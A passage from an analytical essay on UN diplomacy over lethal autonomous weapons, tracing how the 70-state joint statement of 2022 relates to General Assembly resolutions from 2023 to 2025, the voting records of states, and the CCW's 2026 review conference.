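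This answer is convincing for the US-led six, who had not joined such a group before. It is less convincing for Europe, where most of the signatories already coordinate their positions through the EU. Russia, Cuba and India, the main critics of the draft reports in Geneva, did not join. The "building block" is a hope about what governments would do later, and in their speeches France and the United States pointed only to more work in the GGE.

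Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, sees the statement as a sign of growing concern among key states and growing support for action. The text expresses clear concern, but a single statement cannot show that concern was growing, and the United States was still recommending the paper it had submitted months earlier. Kimball's point about support is stronger, because the six governments behind the US-led paper now agreed that "internationally agreed rules and limits" had a place in the framework, though only where "appropriate and necessary".

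Boulanin thinks the statement showed a willingness "even on the part of major military powers" to develop specific norms, and considers this an important prerequisite for a formal process outside the CCW. This is true of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not of China, India or Russia. The norms the United States had in mind could still have been voluntary.

In mid-November, a day before the CCW's parties met in Geneva, Moyes wrote that the convention's procedures and the international situation made a meaningful formal outcome there impossible. He advised the 70 states to use the 2023 talks to refine the content of possible rules, and to build on that work at meetings outside the convention, such as the one planned in Costa Rica. They could then open negotiations in a free-standing process or under a UN mandate, and he wanted them to choose which before the end of 2023.

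## From the statement to the 2023 resolution and the votes that followed

Moyes had hoped the 70 states would choose a negotiating process before the end of 2023. They did not, but Austria brought autonomous weapons to a vote in New York that year. It submitted draft resolution L.56 to the First Committee on 11 October, and the General Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241, its first on the subject.

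### The year between the two texts

Much of the diplomacy in 2023 took place at conferences outside the CCW. On 15 and 16 February, the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit in The Hague on military uses of artificial intelligence in general. A week later, Costa Rica hosted governments from Latin America and the Caribbean in the town of Belén. They issued the Belén Communiqué, which commits them to promoting the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument on autonomy in weapons. Luxembourg held a conference in April. In September, Caribbean governments met in Trinidad and Tobago and adopted a declaration that also favours a treaty. The hosts had planned the Dutch and Costa Rican meetings before Kmentt delivered the joint statement, so neither meeting resulted from it.

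UN Secretary-General António Guterres was by now asking states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument". On 5 October he and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly appealed to world leaders to open negotiations, arguing, as quoted by Computer Weekly, that "setting clear international red lines will benefit all States". Austria submitted its draft six days later, but the appeal is very unlikely to have prompted it. According to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), a cross-regional group of states had developed the text through consultations in Geneva and New York. The draft also asked for far less than the appeal, since it set no deadline and did not call for negotiations.

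The First Committee adopted the draft on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN's *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) names Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the opponents. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 22 December the full Assembly adopted the resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The majority was smaller mainly because 26 members did not vote. Niger, which had opposed the draft in committee, abstained.

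### What the Assembly kept and what it dropped

UN General Assembly resolution 78/241, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), repeats two passages of the joint statement almost word for word. One is the optimistic opening about new technologies and the protection of civilians, and the other is the list of five kinds of concern, in the same order.

| Subject | Joint statement, October 2022 | Resolution 78/241, December 2023 |
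|---|---|---|
| Concerns | Humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical | The same five |
| What is urgent | To adopt "appropriate rules and measures" | "To address the challenges and concerns" |
| Two-tier approach | Reports convergence on it | Not mentioned |
| People and the use of force | "Appropriate control, judgement and involvement" | "The role of humans in the use of force", as a topic for a report |
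| Forum | Praises the CCW and appeals to all UN members | "In particular" the CCW's expert group |
| Next step at the UN | None | A report by the Secretary-General and an agenda item for 2024 |

The 2022 joint statement and the 2023 resolution both use the words "urgent need". The statement applied them to rules and measures, while the resolution applied them to addressing the challenges and understanding them better, which governments can do by attending further meetings without agreeing to any rules.

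The resolution reduces the statement's sentence on human control to a request that the Secretary-General collect views on several topics, including the role of humans. A government that thinks a commander's work ends at launch can answer that request as easily as one that wants constant supervision. The resolution omits the two-tier passage and, apart from the CCW's full title, does not mention prohibiting or regulating any weapon.

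The sponsors probably cut these passages to attract more votes. Unlike a joint statement, a resolution goes before every UN member, and any delegation can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph. Delegations asked for 11 such votes on L.56.

The Assembly added an explicit reference to artificial intelligence and expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation to armed groups, three risks that had come up in the Geneva talks by 2019. The procedural additions mattered more. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to invite views from states, international organizations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report back in 2024 with every submission annexed. Governments outside the CCW could therefore contribute on equal terms. The Assembly also gave autonomous weapons their own item on the 2024 agenda, where delegations could discuss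 the report and table a further resolution.

### Russia's objections

Russia explained its vote before the committee acted. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records the Russian delegate as saying that the draft was "aimed at undermining" the work of the GGE, which Russia considered the "only and best forum" for the subject. The delegate argued that the wording showed an intention to move the discussion to the UN, and that this would divide states.

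Russia also objected to the substance of the draft, which it considered one-sided for dwelling on risks and leaving out the military benefits, including in defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines. Its delegate said autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. Russia thought the sponsors gave undue weight to human rights and ethics, and it opposed both a treaty and a moratorium.

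The complaint that the draft ignored benefits is only partly fair, because the sponsors had kept the sentence about protecting civilians. The resolution also does not set up a rival to the GGE, which it names as the main place to address the problem. But Russia was right that an agenda item and a report would make it easier to continue the discussion in New York, as happened a year later.

Iran, which abstained, complained that the draft did not define the weapons. It also objected to the mention of a conference that had deliberately excluded some UN members.

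In the separate votes, the wording closest to the joint statement was among the least contested. The committee kept the paragraph listing the five concerns by 151 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. China and India voted for that paragraph, though neither had signed the joint statement. The paragraph on the arms race passed by 149 to 1, with India against and China among the 13 abstentions. Five states voted against a reference to the Human Rights Council resolution that Austria had helped to initiate.

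The United States voted for the draft but kept its support narrow. It hoped the Secretary-General's report would contribute to the GGE's work, and rejected "the creation of a parallel process". The delegate said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty, and that the best basis for progress was a set of draft articles that the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom had submitted in Geneva in March 2023. The articles set out how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, which the delegate said had to be done before states could responsibly negotiate a treaty. The United States had taken much the same view of the joint statement a year earlier.

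### Did the statement prepare the resolution?

The campaign Stop Killer Robots describes the resolution as "building upon" the statement of the 70 states. It followed the diplomacy closely, but it had an interest in presenting each step as part of a growing movement, and it does not explain how one text led to the other. The shared wording is better evidence of a connection. Austria wrote the statement and submitted the resolution, and the two lists of concerns are too similar for coincidence. The similarity shows that the drafters reused text, but not that they had planned a resolution when they wrote the statement.

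Most sponsors of the 2023 resolution had also signed the joint statement. Stop Killer Robots lists 43 sponsors, counting Austria, and 36 of them were signatories. That is a high share, since the signatories made up only about a third of the UN's members. But it may reflect Austria's usual partnerships more than the statement itself, because 15 of the 43 belong to the EU. The seven sponsors that had not signed were Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Belize, Cabo Verde, the Maldives, North Macedonia and Trinidad and Tobago. Four of them are Caribbean Community members, and the September conference in Trinidad and Tobago is a more obvious explanation for their support than the statement.

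The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Japan signed the statement but are not on the list of sponsors. Australia, Canada and South Korea are not on it either, so the list includes none of the six governments behind the US-led paper of 2022. This suggests they were willing to support Austria's text without promoting it. But the list is imperfect evidence of reluctance, because it also omits Chile, which had proposed elements of a treaty in 2022, and more governments may have added their names at the meeting.

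Little in the statement suggests a planned sequence. The 70 states announced no resolution and asked for an outcome only from the GGE in Geneva. The Belén communiqué, the Caribbean declaration and the appeals by Guterres and the ICRC would all have encouraged a resolution even without the joint statement.

The voting figures are a further reason for caution. According to the UN General Assembly's country-by-country record, 64 signatories and 88 non-signatories voted for resolution 78/241 in December, and 4 states voted against it. The resolution would have passed comfortably without the signatories' votes, so the statement cannot have been necessary for the majority.

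Even so, the statement probably made the 2023 resolution easier to write and harder for western military powers to oppose. By October 2022 Austria had a text that the United States, the United Kingdom and France had publicly accepted, so the passages it reused a year later could hardly surprise them. It also had a list of governments to approach as sponsors. There is no good evidence that Austria intended this from the start, or that the resolution depended on the statement.

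### How the signatories voted later

The Assembly adopted further resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025. The table covers the 69 signatories that have a vote.

| Resolution | Result (yes–no–abstain) | Signatories in favour | Signatories against | Signatories abstaining | Signatories not voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 79/62, 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | 63 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
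| 80/57, 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Up to 67 | 1 | 1 | Any of the other 67 |

The five signatories absent from the 2023 vote were the Bahamas, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Fiji, Sierra Leone and Venezuela. Three of them sponsored the resolution, so absence is weak evidence of a government's views. The figures for 2025 come from a UN press release that names only the states that opposed or abstained.

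The Assembly went further in resolution 79/62, arranging talks on autonomous weapons in New York. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) describes these as the first to include all states. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. The UN General Assembly's voting record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), lists Estonia, Fiji, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania as the only signatories of the joint statement that abstained. India also abstained, having voted no the year before.

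All of the five except Fiji are NATO members close to Russia, and Poland and Ukraine also abstained. The countries near Russia may have wanted to keep military options open during the war in Ukraine, but Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of any EU country, voted yes. The war was also already in its second year when six of these seven governments supported resolution 78/241; Fiji was absent. The main new element in 2024 was the talks in New York, which may have looked like the parallel process the United States had warned against. None of the five signatories abstained or voted no in 2025, when the Assembly did not arrange a new round of talks.

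The United States voted for the New York talks in 2024. A year later it voted against resolution 80/57, alongside Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Argentina abstained. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records the vote but gives no reasons for either decision.

One possible reason is that the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), resolution 80/57, calls on the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The United States had called a treaty premature in 2023. Otherwise, the resolution was closer than its predecessor to what Washington had asked for, because it concentrated the work in the CCW and only encouraged "further exchanges" elsewhere.

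A change in American policy is the more likely explanation. The second Trump administration took office in January 2025, between the two votes. On the day it opposed resolution 80/57, the United States also voted against resolutions on military AI, on AI in nuclear command systems and on transparency in outer space. Argentina voted against the resolution on nuclear command systems and abstained on the other two. A change of government cannot explain Argentina's abstention on resolution 80/57, because President Javier Milei had been in office since December 2023 and his government had supported the first two resolutions on autonomous weapons. Argentina had probably moved closer to Washington's positions. Its shift was larger than the American one, since in 2022 it had co-sponsored a roadmap towards a binding protocol and now it would not vote for a text that only mentioned future negotiations.

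By 2025 the Assembly had restored some of what it had dropped from the joint statement. It reaffirmed that any weapon "that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law must not be used", which is the existing rule behind the first of the two tiers. It stressed the role of humans in ensuring responsibility, accountability and compliance with the law, but still did not use the word "control". It brought back the two-tier approach only indirectly, by noting, without endorsing, the Secretary-General's call for a treaty along those lines.

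In October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The total does not show whether the United States or Argentina had changed position.

### The return to Geneva

On 17 November 2023, between the committee vote and the Assembly's, the CCW's parties gave the GGE a more definite task, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that this was not a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The group's Dutch chair developed the elements in a rolling text. In September 2025, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Brazil read a joint statement in which 42 countries called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in the CCW. These countries said they were ready to negotiate,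 which Austria's group had avoided saying in 2022. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported that view, including Brazil, which had not signed the 2022 statement. That same month, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The CCW's review conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, was to decide on negotiations. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, recounts in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that Russia blocked the opening session over the EU's speaking rights and that the whole week remained informal. After overnight talks, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The 70 states had also used "elaborate" in 2022, but without requiring consensus. Rauf says that the 2026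 text does not use "negotiate" and that Russia insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from the United States and Russia, and reports that states left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. Rauf expects the states most committed to binding rules to become more willing to pursue them outside the CCW if it remains blocked.
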